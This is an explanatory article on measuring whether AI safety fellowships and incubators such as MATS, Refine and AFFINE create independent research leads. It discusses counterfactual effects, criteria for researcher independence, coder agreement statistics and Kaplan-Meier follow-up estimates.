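# How to measure whether programs create independent AI safety research leads

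## What these programs promise and what has to be measured

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Many people enter the field through short programs outside university degrees, such as fellowships, camps, incubators and mentorship schemes. These programs select applicants, support them for weeks or months, and help them find jobs or grants. Some of these programs aim to do more than fill vacancies. MATS, one of the best known, hopes its alumni will join existing organisations, found new ones or pursue research independently, according to the retrospective by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues on its winter 2023–24 cohort.

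The last two hopes concern independent leads. An independent lead is a researcher who chooses the research direction, is responsible for its results, and can get people or money for it without a supervisor. A lead pursues a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions, with reasons why answering them would reduce risk from AI and a plan for answering them. Testing whether a program produces independent leads starts with looking at what its participants do there.

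### What participants do

The largest programs work as apprenticeships. At MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), fellows work full time with a mentor in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks, and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* program description, fellows and mentors develop research directions together, "with increasing independence". Mentors differ in how much independence they give. The mentors of a cybersecurity benchmarks group assign the direction and let fellows choose their tactics, while a biosecurity mentor in the same cohort gives fellows wide latitude to scope their own project.

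SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a lighter commitment. Participants work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, on one of more than 130 mentored projects in the spring 2026 round, and applicants need no research experience. The AI company Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with their mentor. Anthropic reports that it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time. A fellow could count towards both percentages without ever having set a research direction.

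AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program in which participants form teams around projects that the organisers have approved in advance. Each project lead proposes a project, picks the team and guides the work for at least ten hours a week, so some participants lead from the first day. But leads of research projects must already have research experience, for which a year of a PhD or an earlier program such as MATS is enough. Counting them as leads the camp produced would overstate its effect, because the camp admitted them on the basis that they could already do much of the job.

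Other organisers ask participants to find a direction of their own. Fellows in the *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explore the field for two weeks and then choose a topic with a supervisor's input. Refine, a three-month incubator that the start-up Conjecture hosted in London in 2022, went much further. Its organiser thought that existing programs trained apprentices for established research directions, and he wanted a first cohort of four or five people who would find new directions, test them and get them funded. Fellows did not have to work on Conjecture's agenda or on his.

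The newest attempt of this kind is AFFINE, a month-long seminar in the Czech countryside on aligning superintelligent AI, which means making systems far more capable than people pursue what people want. The organisers wrote in their funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, that they wanted more people able to attempt pieces of a solution, explain the problem to governments, and start sound organisations once money is plentiful. They expected no new research during the program. Johannes C. Mayer, commenting on the proposal, objected that it didn't explain how anyone learns to do original alignment research. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the seminar, replied that the team would try hard to teach those skills but did not expect most participants to acquire them. Thirty fellows attended the first seminar, and AFFINE has scheduled a second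 for January and is planning a longer fellowship.

### Why leads matter

The best recent evidence on demand comes from John Teichman's interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Interviewees repeatedly complained of a shortage of senior people who can supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so even organisations with money cannot take on the applicants they attract. They hire the rare candidate who needs almost no supervision and turn away promising juniors, who then have less chance of becoming senior. If that account is right, an extra lead is worth more than an extra researcher, because a lead can also take on juniors.

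Meanwhile, the supply of junior researchers is growing quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish technical research programs in 2026. Żurek made the estimate partway through the year, and it may count some fellows twice because people often move from one program to the next. Even so, the number is large for a field that Rocket and colleagues had estimated at about 500 technical researchers two years earlier.

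Employers do not necessarily want leads, though. For an earlier MATS report, yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 and sorted researchers into three types:

- *Connectors* are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and open new directions. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger are among their examples.
- *Iterators* are strong experimentalists who run many tests in quick succession and learn from each. Ethan Perez is the central example.
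- *Amplifiers* know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

In 2024 most organisations wanted iterators, nearly all expected to need amplifiers as they grew, and few wanted connectors. Small research groups mostly existed to carry out one connector's vision and had little need for a second connector. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few promising existing directions to many speculative new ones. yams and colleagues suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced connectors.

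The preference for iterators still held in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. *AFFINE* (2026), a retrospective by the programme's organisers, similarly argues that AI systems will improve fastest at research within an established frame, where good performance is easier to recognise and reward.

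Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also has an interest in the findings, since it trains the people in question. When a reader asked whether the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman answered that he had not formally checked, but his impression was that the three types remained sound and the emphasis was shifting. The shortage of supervisors looks well supported by hiring managers' daily experience, but the coming demand for connectors is a prediction.

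*(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The shortage of supervisors is something these interviewees deal with every day; the coming demand for connectors is a prediction.")*

A connector also differs from an independent lead. Perez, the example of an iterator, directs research that other people carry out, and a connector whom nobody will fund has no research to lead. The distinction matters because programs have an incentive to fill current vacancies. Organisers who want as many alumni as possible in jobs should train iterators for existing teams, even if, as Teichman suggests, the field might gain more from people who set agendas.

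### One percentage, four questions

In autumn 2026 MATS advertised that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS had earlier announced that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. Żurek warns against assuming similar rates for other fellowships, because MATS is prestigious and fewer people may stay in the field after short or remote programs.

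Even if the 75% is exactly right, it doesn't show how many alumni lead, because it counts an engineer who carries out a manager's plan the same as the founder of a laboratory. The share of co-founders comes closer, but it may include people who run the finances, and it leaves out those who lead teams inside existing companies or universities. Mentors can't always tell by the end of a program either, because three-month projects, according to some of Teichman's interviewees, are often too short to separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

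Evaluations also need to measure how many people lead research because of the program, which no count of alumni can show, and how good their research is. MATS lists more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations, but when a mentor supplied the question, a much-cited paper is weak evidence that the fellow can find good questions. Funders also need to know how much money and mentor time each additional lead required, counting only leads who would not have existed, or not by the date of measurement, without the program. In the survey by Rocket and colleagues, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more scholar would take time away from their own projects.

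Sandy Tanwisuth, another commenter on AFFINE's proposal, warned that rewarding what the field can measure now may leave too little support for exploratory work whose value appears only later. This is a good reason to distrust early paper counts, but a weaker reason to skip the four questions, because a program for exploratory researchers also has to show eventually that some of them did exploratory work.

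### An invented cohort

A hypothetical program receives 1,000 applications and admits 40 people. Three years later, 10 of the 40 (25%) are independent leads, as are 48 of the 960 rejected applicants (5%). The organisers might conclude that the program raised the rate by 20 percentage points and so created eight leads.

If the program had been closed for the same three years, six of the 40 people in this example would have become leads anyway, through a doctorate, a job or another fellowship. What would have happened to the same people without the program is called the counterfactual. Evaluators have to estimate it because nobody can observe it. In this example the counterfactual rate is 15%, so the program created four additional leads, half the number that the organisers claimed.

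The other half of the gap is a selection effect, a difference that comes from whom the program admits. Even with the program closed, the admitted group would have outperformed the rejected one by 15% to 5%. In full:

25% − 5% = (25% − 15%) + (15% − 5%)

The left side is the observable gap, the first bracket is the program's effect, and the second is selection. If the program cost $2 million, each of its ten leads cost $200,000, but each of the four additional leads cost $500,000. If only two of those four pursue agendas worth having, each of those two cost $1 million. If one of the four would have become a lead in year five without the program, the program only made that happen sooner.

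There is good reason to expect that real programs select strongly. Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. yams and colleagues wrote of MATS that "identification does a lot of the heavy lifting", because research skill takes years to build and the main phase then lasted ten weeks. There is also direct but limited evidence about what participants would have done otherwise. When Rocket and colleagues asked scholars what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% named independent alignment research with a mentor, and 21% named a job at a technology company outside alignment. Those answers are guesses about a single winter, and they don't show who would have been leading research three years later.

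Programs can fairly reply that finding talented people is itself a service. Teichman found that employers trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague they know, more than credentials or even publications. A fellow who learned nothing in three months could still leave with a mentor's recommendation, win a grant because of it and become a lead. That lead belongs in the first bracket, because the fellow would have had neither the recommendation nor the grant without the program. The selection effect covers only the success that the same people would have had anyway.

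## Deciding who counts as an independent lead

To count ten independent leads in the invented cohort of forty above, somebody had to decide who qualified. That decision is harder with real careers. For example, an alumnus may run half of a project on a grant that a former mentor helped write. An evaluator therefore needs a test that two people, working separately from the same records, would apply the same way.

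Grant agencies and universities have struggled for years to decide who counts as independent. For *The gendered nature of independence in the context of research funding*, Schiffbaenker, Haas and Holzinger (2022) interviewed reviewers for a prestigious European research grant who had to consider whether applicants were independent. Between them, the reviewers had five different ideas of what the word meant, only two of them directly linked to the applicant's relationship with a supervisor. Vague standards also leave room for prejudice. *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data* (van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2019) cites evidence that evaluators often considered women dependent on their supervisors and men independent, even when the men had followed their supervisors' lines of research.

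### What each criterion misses

The obvious criterion is whether somebody **chooses their own research questions**. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research, used it in 2021, when it defined independent researchers as people employed for "self-directed research, rather than carrying out another individual's research programme". Its organisers expected most postdoctoral assistants to fall outside the definition, unless they had significant input into the design of the research or led a substantial part of it. Small changes of wording matter, because the University of Cambridge's *Staff eligibility in REF2021* contrasted independent researchers with people who work *solely* under direction, which a generous coder could read as admitting anyone with a side project. It can also be hard to establish who chose a question, because the choice leaves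 few traces and an alumnus and a mentor may each remember having had the idea.

**Funding** leaves better records. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* treated scientists as independent once they had applied for a major US government research grant as principal investigator, the person responsible for the grant, whether or not they won it. American universities typically don't let postdocs apply in that role, so an application implies a more senior post. It doesn't imply this in AI safety, where people outside universities can apply for grants to fund their own work. Winning a grant is better evidence, but this measure still misses people. *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* followed early-career award holders until they became the contact investigator on an independent grant. The paper describes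 this as capturing "administrative leadership" and leaving out the other investigators on shared grants. Grant records also miss team leads at AI companies, who get staff and computing from their employer.

**Directing other people** is another visible but imperfect sign of independence. The Karolinska Institute in Sweden accepts supervision of a PhD student as one such sign, but a manager can direct eight people on a plan that someone more senior wrote, and an independent theorist may work alone.

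In the laboratory sciences, the **last or corresponding author** is often the person who ran the project. But some mathematical fields list authors alphabetically, and the head of a group may be listed last on papers they barely shaped. A Swedish working party, which van den Besselaar and Sandström quote, described the opposite error, in which young researchers in large networks can have many papers but no prominent place on any of them.

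The European Research Council expects applicants for its Starting Grants to have at least one **publication without their PhD supervisor**. Van den Besselaar and Sandström consider this criterion easy to manipulate, because a supervisor who knows the rule can stay off a paper. They also found applicants who listed papers written without their supervisor but with a co-supervisor.

The final criterion is whether other researchers **take up the work** by citing it, extending it or using its tools. Uptake takes time, so this criterion misses new agendas, and it credits people whose mentors supplied the idea. It also mixes independence with the quality of an agenda, which needs a separate judgement. Imperial College London's committees didn't consider the quality of anyone's publications when they decided which staff were independent for the REF.

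### The Refine pilot

The Refine incubator shows how much can depend on the definition of an independent lead. Its founder feared that apprentices would absorb their mentors' view of the problem and find it hard to explore a very different one, so he acted as a generalist mentor himself. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes a plan for participants to spend two weeks on the philosophy of science and of alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, hearing criticism and writing up the results. The founder selected people first for being "relentlessly resourceful", then for unusual ideas, and finally for their understanding of alignment. Of the five participants, two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own and one was fairly new to it.

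The founder published his assessment in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), a few weeks after the program ended. The program had aimed to increase the number of conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Two of the five participants were pursuing promising research ideas of their own, but neither idea was radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing one. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth felt a need to learn more before working directly on alignment. The founder scored this as 0 out of 5 and wrote that the pilot had failed on its original metric.

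The same five people produce very different results under looser definitions:

| Who counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Has a radically different agenda | 0 of 5 |
| Is pursuing a research bet of their own | 2 of 5 |
| Is pursuing or still building one | 3 of 5 |
| Has found a direction of their own, in research or field-building | 4 of 5 |
| Would highly recommend the program | 5 of 5 |

The last row is a satisfaction score, which the table includes because programs often report satisfaction. All five participants also said that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Between zero and two of them count as independent leads under the previous section's definition, because two had chosen their directions but the founder didn't report whether anybody was paying for the work.

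The pilot's score of zero may be too harsh, because radically new agendas are rare even among experienced researchers and the cohort had only five people. If each participant had a 20% chance of producing one, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of them did (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The result therefore doesn't show whether the program never works or works for one person in five.

The founder was also the only scorer, and he hadn't written down how different "radically different" had to be. He had turned the goal into a description of the people he wanted to admit, which helps with selection but not with recognising success afterwards. Five established researchers had agreed to judge whether the work of at least some participants excited them. Four of them were on the founder's list of the kind of researcher he hoped to produce, so they were well placed to judge. The retrospective doesn't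 give their verdicts on individual agendas. It reports feedback from several researchers that participants understood the problem deeply, as well as some negative feedback.

Still, the founder used the number he had committed to, although others would have made the program look better, including about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. He blamed the result on a lack of focus. He had advertised mainly within the effective altruism and rationalist communities, so linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. Every participant was also weak on at least one trait that independent work requires.

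He had also come to doubt the goal of creating new researchers. He argued that it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. That might be right if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own, but he thought he had a promising approach and that other people were better at running programs. Much of this argument is about how one person should spend his time, and it doesn't settle whether the field needs more people who set research agendas. But part of it applies to every program, because independent leads are a means to reducing risk, and a program can produce them without reducing it.

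A reader of *What I Learned Running Refine* asked whether anyone had comparable statistics for MATS or similar programs, and the founder knew of none.

### Calculating independence from publications

A formula would avoid some of these disputes. Van den Besselaar and Sandström compare a researcher's publications with those of the former PhD supervisor, using four quantities:

- *E*, the supervisor's eigenvector centrality in the researcher's network of co-authors. People score highly on this measure when they have links to others who are themselves well connected. The researcher scores 1 in his or her own network, so a supervisor close to 1 is almost as central to it as the researcher.
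- *K*, the supervisor's clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible pairs among the supervisor's contacts in that network who have also published together. A high value suggests that the supervisor belongs to one tight group and that the researcher has other collaborators outside it.
- *P*, the share of the researcher's papers that the supervisor did not co-author.
- *T*, the share of the researcher's topics in which the supervisor is not active.

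*T* takes the most work. Two papers are similar to the extent that they cite the same sources. Their similarity is the number of references they share divided by the square root of the product of their reference counts. If one paper has 25 references, another has 36, and they share six, their similarity is 6 ÷ √(25 × 36) = 0.2. An algorithm then groups similar papers into topics. The data include the supervisor's papers from the ten years before the researcher's PhD, so an evaluator can check who entered a topic first.

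The overall score is:

independence = [(1 − *E*) + *K* + *P* + 2*T*] ÷ 4

The authors doubled *T* because its values ran only from 0 to 0.5, while the other three could run from 0 to 1. But the definition of *T* allows values above 0.5, so a researcher who works mostly on new topics could score more than 1.

They tried the formula on four researchers whom university managers had considered very promising early in their careers. RA and RB worked in one specialty, and RC and RD in another.

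| Researcher | *E* | *K* | *P* | *T* | Score | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Full professor |
| RA | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.76 | Full professor |
| RD | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Left for industry |
| RB | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Left for industry |

For RC, the calculation is (0.96 + 0.76 + 0.83 + 1.00) ÷ 4 = 0.89. In both pairs, the researcher with the lower independence score had the greater citation impact, so ranking by citations would have reversed their order. A quarter of RD's papers had no supervisor as a co-author, which is enough to satisfy the European Research Council's criterion, but they were all on topics where the supervisors had been publishing for years.

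Four people are enough to illustrate the method but too few to validate it, and the paper describes itself as a proof of concept. The measure of success would also need to change for AI safety, because someone who leaves a university for a company may go on to lead a team there.

The larger difficulty is that the calculation needs papers with reference lists in a citation index, and the paper warns that its topic clustering doesn't work on small sets of papers. The four researchers it studied had careers of roughly a decade or more. Refine's participants produced about 25 forum posts in three months, and these would not appear in Web of Science, the index used in the paper. Unpublished research inside an AI company leaves nothing to analyse. VU Amsterdam's *New metrics need fresh data* (2013) announced a study that calculated similar measures from a web crawl instead of a traditional publication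 database. A crawl like this could solve part of the problem by picking up preprints and conference papers, but it would still miss internal memos.

Large laboratory papers are hard to use for measuring independence, even when they are public. If everyone in a group signs every paper, all the members are linked to each other in the co-author network, and van den Besselaar and Sandström concede that the indicator can't isolate one person's contribution. The formula also measures distance from only one former supervisor. An alumnus who leaves a mentor's agenda to carry out a new manager's plan would look highly independent, so they suggest repeating the calculation for every frequent co-author.

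Mentorship programs do have the advantage of already knowing who mentored whom. Identifying each researcher's PhD supervisor was the main data problem in *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?* (2022), a follow-up that used the Scopus database. Coders could use the indicator to find cases that need a closer look among alumni with long publication records, but most alumni of a three-month program would have too few publications for it to be useful.

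### A test that coders can apply

Since no criterion is enough alone, an evaluator has to combine several. A workable test has three conditions, and a person must meet all of them on the same date:

1. *Direction.* The person chose the main question of a current research project and can change it without a supervisor's permission.
2. *Responsibility.* The person answers for the results, for example as principal investigator, sole or senior author, or named head of the project.
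3. *Resources.* Somebody else has committed money, staff or computing to the project because of a proposal that the person made. The commitment is worth at least six months of one researcher's full-time work.

The six-month threshold is arbitrary, as any threshold would be. Imperial College London's *Identifying research independence* ordinarily set its equivalent threshold at a grant of at least £50,000. A threshold in months of work suits AI safety better than one in money, because salaries differ so much between AI companies and small nonprofits. Imperial also listed in advance the fellowships that require independence, so its committees didn't have to argue about each one.

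Coders also need rules for what counts as evidence. For direction, they could require a proposal or research plan from the time, plus confirmation from a colleague who has no connection with the program. If the records don't show whether someone meets a condition, the coder should enter "unclear", and the evaluation should report how many cases were unclear. Coders should also apply the same test to each person's situation on the day of admission, because anyone who would have passed then is not a new lead. Some Refine participants, for example, already worked in alignment.

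Five invented alumni show what the test does:

- A founder started a research organisation four years ago. He now spends his time on hiring and fundraising, and a chief scientist decides what to study.
- A team lead at an AI company manages six people. She inherited the agenda from her predecessor and needs her manager's approval to change it.
- A self-funded researcher lives on savings and pursues his own agenda. Nobody has cited, extended or paid for the work.
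- A PhD student devised an original agenda and her supervisor lets her pursue it. The money comes from a grant that the supervisor won for something else.
- A nonprofit director chooses the questions that her five researchers study. She defends the results in public and raised the grants herself.

The table compares the full test with three simpler definitions. *Position* means directing at least two people or controlling six months of research money. *Direction* means meeting only the first condition of the full test. *Either* means meeting at least one of these two definitions. For the REF, Bournemouth University similarly required research-only staff to meet at least one of two indicators.

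| Alumnus | Position | Direction | Either | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Team lead | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Self-funded researcher | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| PhD student | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nonprofit director | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Leads** | **3** | **3** | **5** | **1** |

The program could claim a success rate of 20%, 60% or 100% without misreporting any facts about its alumni. The first two columns have the same total, but only the director appears in both, so two evaluations could report the same percentage while counting mostly different people.

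The founder fails the test, though he may have done more for the field than anyone else in the table and would probably have passed four years ago. An evaluation could report separately how many alumni have ever passed. The self-funded researcher fails because his savings are not evidence that anyone else would back him. However, funders can be wrong, and a test that relies on their judgement will miss original people they overlook. It makes sense to count him and the PhD student as self-directed researchers and report that number alongside the number of leads. If the student won a fellowship with her own proposal and answered for the results, she would become a lead even if her research stayed the same.

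The director's result depends on what her nonprofit does. If she ran a training program with the same budget and set no research questions, she would not meet the direction criterion. According to MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams et al., 2024), amplifiers staff most field-building organisations. A coder who saw only her job title couldn't tell whether she met the criterion.

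### People who direct AI agents

A researcher who manages no one can pass the test, for example one who sets the questions, runs the experiments with AI agents and wins a grant of computing time. The number of agents a researcher runs isn't evidence of leadership, because anyone with an account can start dozens of them.

Responsibility is the harder condition in such a case. Teichman's interviewees at MATS reported that experienced engineers recognise and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically. AFFINE similarly argues that it is very difficult to evaluate intellectual work that one could not do oneself. A coder assessing a possible lead could therefore ask whether that person can, without help from the agents, explain the main result and say what would show it to be wrong. If an agent suggested the question, the person can still meet the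 first condition by choosing it over others for reasons they can defend, just as human leads often pick up ideas from their students.

A stricter rule would require a lead to supervise people. There is a good argument for this, since someone who directs only software does nothing to ease the shortage of people who can supervise juniors. But the rule would also exclude lone theorists, whose work may be exactly what a program was meant to encourage. Coders can record "supervises people" as a separate item, so that a funder who cares about mentoring capacity can count only those leads.

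### Agreement between coders

Suppose two coders apply the test to the 40 alumni of the invented cohort, and each finds ten leads. Six people are on both lists, and four more are on each list alone. The coders agree that the remaining 26 are not leads, so they agree on 32 of the 40 alumni, or 80%.

That sounds good, but they would often agree by luck. Each coder says yes to a quarter of the alumni, so two coders who handed out their answers at random would both say yes in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cases and both say no in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%. Together that makes 62.5%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

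κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.47 is "moderate", which is weak support for a figure that will influence a funding decision. The coders' disagreement doesn't show in the headline figure, because both would report that 25% of alumni became leads.

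When leads are rare, kappa can be low even though the coders agree on almost everyone. If each coder found only two leads among the 40 alumni and they agreed on one of them, their raw agreement would be 95%, but kappa would be about 0.47. An evaluation should therefore also publish how many alumni both coders accepted, how many both rejected, and how many each accepted alone.

High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right, because two people who treat every "research director" as a lead will agree perfectly and make the same mistakes. Kappa is most useful as a warning during a trial run. Coders can practise on people from outside the cohort, find which condition causes the disagreements, and rewrite it before they code the alumni. A third person then needs to settle any remaining disagreements. At Imperial, faculty committees made the initial decisions, and a central group ruled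 on the unclear cases and confirmed the final result.

### Fixing the definition before seeing the outcomes

An organiser who already knows what happened to the alumni can find a definition that suits the results, perhaps without meaning to. It seems natural to define leadership by position if three alumni run organisations, or by direction if three have unusual research ideas and no money. The founder of Refine could truthfully have announced that three of his five participants had research bets or were building them. He reported zero because he had stated the goal before the program began.

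Organisers can commit to a definition by publishing its conditions, thresholds, rules of evidence and measurement date before anyone collects outcomes. Fixing both a strict definition and a looser one in advance gives more information than using either alone, but organisers should also say beforehand which one will supply the headline figure. If they add another definition later, they should label its results as based on a later addition.

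Programs can keep individual disputes from reopening the criteria by limiting the grounds for appeal, as Imperial did. Its staff could appeal on grounds of discrimination, faulty procedure or new evidence, but not simply because they disagreed with the decision. Imperial also promised not to use the decisions in promotion or pay, and warned against drawing conclusions from them in other contexts. Programs can't lower the stakes that way, because funders will use the results to decide whether to pay for another cohort.

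Fixed definitions can become outdated. Refine's founder changed his mind about his own target within months, and a rule written before AI agents were useful might have required a lead to have human staff. Organisers can deal with this by adding a new definition, dating the change and reporting results under both definitions for at least one cohort. It is harder to prevent programs from gaming a definition. Once a program announces that a six-month grant makes somebody a lead, it has a reason to help every alumnus apply for one. The grant would then meet the third condition, but coders would still have to establish who chose the research question.

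## Choosing how long to follow alumni

After defining an independent lead, organisers have to decide when to apply the definition. MATS contacted scholars about five months after a research extension that ended in July 2024, and 18 of 36 answered. Of those 18, one had co-founded an organisation, a third were doing independent research, and 17% had no job. It was too early to tell how many of them would lead. An independent researcher on a small grant might win a larger one and hire people, or run out of money and leave the field.

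American medical research has much longer records. The K99 is the early-career award described above, and the R01 is the standard large grant for an independent project. *Trends in NIH-supported career development funding* found that 30% of K99 holders had won an R01 within five years and 48% within seven, although the two figures cover slightly different award years. *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding* (Michelson, 2022) followed 6,744 other career awards. Of the recipients who later won an R01, half took more than 5.6 years and a quarter more than 7.5. AI safety researchers can probably become independent sooner, because most of the awards Michelson studied lasted five years.

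Even papers take time to appear. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists at least one publication for 57 of 75 fellows (76%) from the sixth cohort and its extension, but for only 12 of 87 (14%) from the ninth. MATS warns against comparing the raw rates because the sixth cohort had about two years to publish and the ninth had only about six months.

A long follow-up also has drawbacks. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so nine more would start during a three-year follow-up, and funders would have to decide on most of them without the results. By then the program might have different mentors and admission rules. Alumni would also have had other jobs, grants and mentors, which would make it harder to say what the program contributed.

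### Three proposed horizons

In a 2026 debate about how programs evaluate themselves, participants suggested very different follow-up periods. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, wrote that its most important outputs, such as new research nonprofits, leading roles in existing teams and research that defines a field, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who had audited 17 programs, proposed checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. A commenter who drew on global health research thought measuring effects on careers might take three to five years.

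These proposals concern different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone can take a job within weeks of leaving a program, but developing a research direction and persuading others to fund it takes longer.

They also start counting from different moments. A MATS fellow can spend 12 weeks in the main program and another 12 months in the extension. Eighteen months after the admission decision, that fellow would have been out of the program for at most three months. Six months after the main program, they would still be in the extension. The admission decision is the better starting point because an evaluator can follow accepted and rejected applicants from the same day.

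Programs that claim to produce leads should report the share of alumni who have become leads at fixed intervals from admission. Three years is a reasonable minimum for the headline figure, with an interim count at 18 months. A cutoff on graduation dates alone leaves alumni with unequal follow-up times. When MATS announced in 2025 that 10% of alumni had co-founded start-ups, it counted only alumni who had graduated before 2025. That sensibly excluded people who had barely had time to found anything, but it still combined alumni with less than a year of follow-up and alumni with more than three.

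### What famous careers can show

Some well-known alumni founded organisations within Kidd's range or sooner. Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland were both in the winter 2022–23 cohort, which had 58 scholars according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. On 30 May 2023, Hobbhahn's *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023) introduced an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Hoogland's organisation, Timaeus, studies how AI systems develop during training. It dates the start of its planning to June 2023 and went public that October.

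Hobbhahn's path looks longer if we measure it from an earlier date. Posting as mariushobbhahn, he wrote that he had taken part in the 2021–22 AI Safety Camp. His website also lists a 2022 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for independent safety research. If that grant was large enough and came before MATS admitted him, he may already have been a lead under the test in the previous section.

Other careers are harder to classify. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features Joseph Bloom, from the fifth cohort, who now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. A coder would need to know when he got that role and how freely he can choose the team's questions. Thomas Larsen, from the summer 2022 cohort, continued his research at another institute, left to found an advocacy organisation, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. Whether he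 passes the test could depend on the follow-up date.

MATS chose these examples from 631 participants, so they don't show how common such careers are or how long they usually take. Hobbhahn and Hoogland make up about 3% of their cohort. Famous cases also make the path to leadership look quicker than it is, because a 2026 website that features someone who founded a group a few months after the program can't yet include a classmate who will found one in 2028.

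### Censoring and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

Statisticians call an outcome censored when follow-up ends before it has had time to appear. The evaluator knows that the future founder was not a lead by 2026, but not what happens after that.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for such data in 1958. They wrote about deaths, but *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* explains that the method works for any event that either has or hasn't happened to a person. Here the event is passing the test for an independent lead for the first time, so the result is the share of alumni who have ever become leads, including any who have since stopped.

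Suppose a program has admitted three cohorts of 40 people, none of whom were leads at admission:

| Cohort | Follow-up | New leads in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 3 years | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Middle | 2 years | 2 | 3 | – | 5 |
| Newest | 1 year | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| **All** | | **6** | **6** | **3** | **15** |

The raw share is 15 of 120, or 12.5%. This underestimates the share of people who become leads within three years, because it counts members of the newest cohort who aren't leads yet as failures, even though they still have two years left.

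The Kaplan-Meier method takes one year at a time and uses only the people whom the evaluator could observe in that year. These people are called "at risk", which here means that they could become research leads that year.

1. In year one, all 120 people are at risk and 6 become leads. The share who don't is 114 ÷ 120 = 0.95.
2. The 6 leads drop out of the calculation, as do the other 38 members of the newest cohort, whose follow-up has ended. That leaves 76 people, of whom 6 become leads in year two. The share who don't is 70 ÷ 76 ≈ 0.921.
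3. Another 6 leads drop out, along with the remaining 35 members of the middle cohort. That leaves 35 people, of whom 3 become leads in year three. The share who don't is 32 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.914.

To remain a non-lead for three years, a person has to remain one in each year, so the evaluator multiplies the three shares:

0.95 × 0.921 × 0.914 ≈ 0.80

The estimated share who become leads within three years is therefore 1 − 0.80 = 20%. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* gives the general formula:

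S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

*S*(*t*) is the share of alumni who have not become leads by time *t*, *dᵢ* is the number who become leads at step *i*, and *nᵢ* is the number at risk just before that step. An evaluator with exact dates would use a step for each date when someone becomes a lead, instead of one step per year.

The oldest cohort alone gives the same estimate, 20%, because 8 of its 40 members became leads. Including the other cohorts makes the estimate modestly more precise. With the usual standard error formula, the 95% interval around the Kaplan-Meier estimate runs from about 10% to 30%, compared with about 8% to 32% for the oldest cohort alone. A funder would still not know whether the program produces one lead for every ten people it admits or one for every three.

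### When cohorts are not alike

The method assumes that people whose follow-up has ended are as likely to become leads later as those still being followed. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* calls this independent censoring and warns that estimates can be biased without it. In the example, all the data on year three come from 35 people in the oldest cohort. If only one in 35 members of the newer cohorts became a lead in their third year, instead of three in 35, their three-year share would be 15%.

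Real cohorts change over time. MATS had 58 scholars in winter 2022–23 and now admits about 120 per cohort. In summer 2026 it reviewed applications centrally for the first time, rather than separately in each mentor's stream, and its autumn 2026 fellowship added a track for people who want to found organisations. That track will probably produce more founders even if the training hasn't improved. Growth in the field could raise or lower results, because new organisations create openings for leads while thousands of new fellows compete for the same grants and supervisors.

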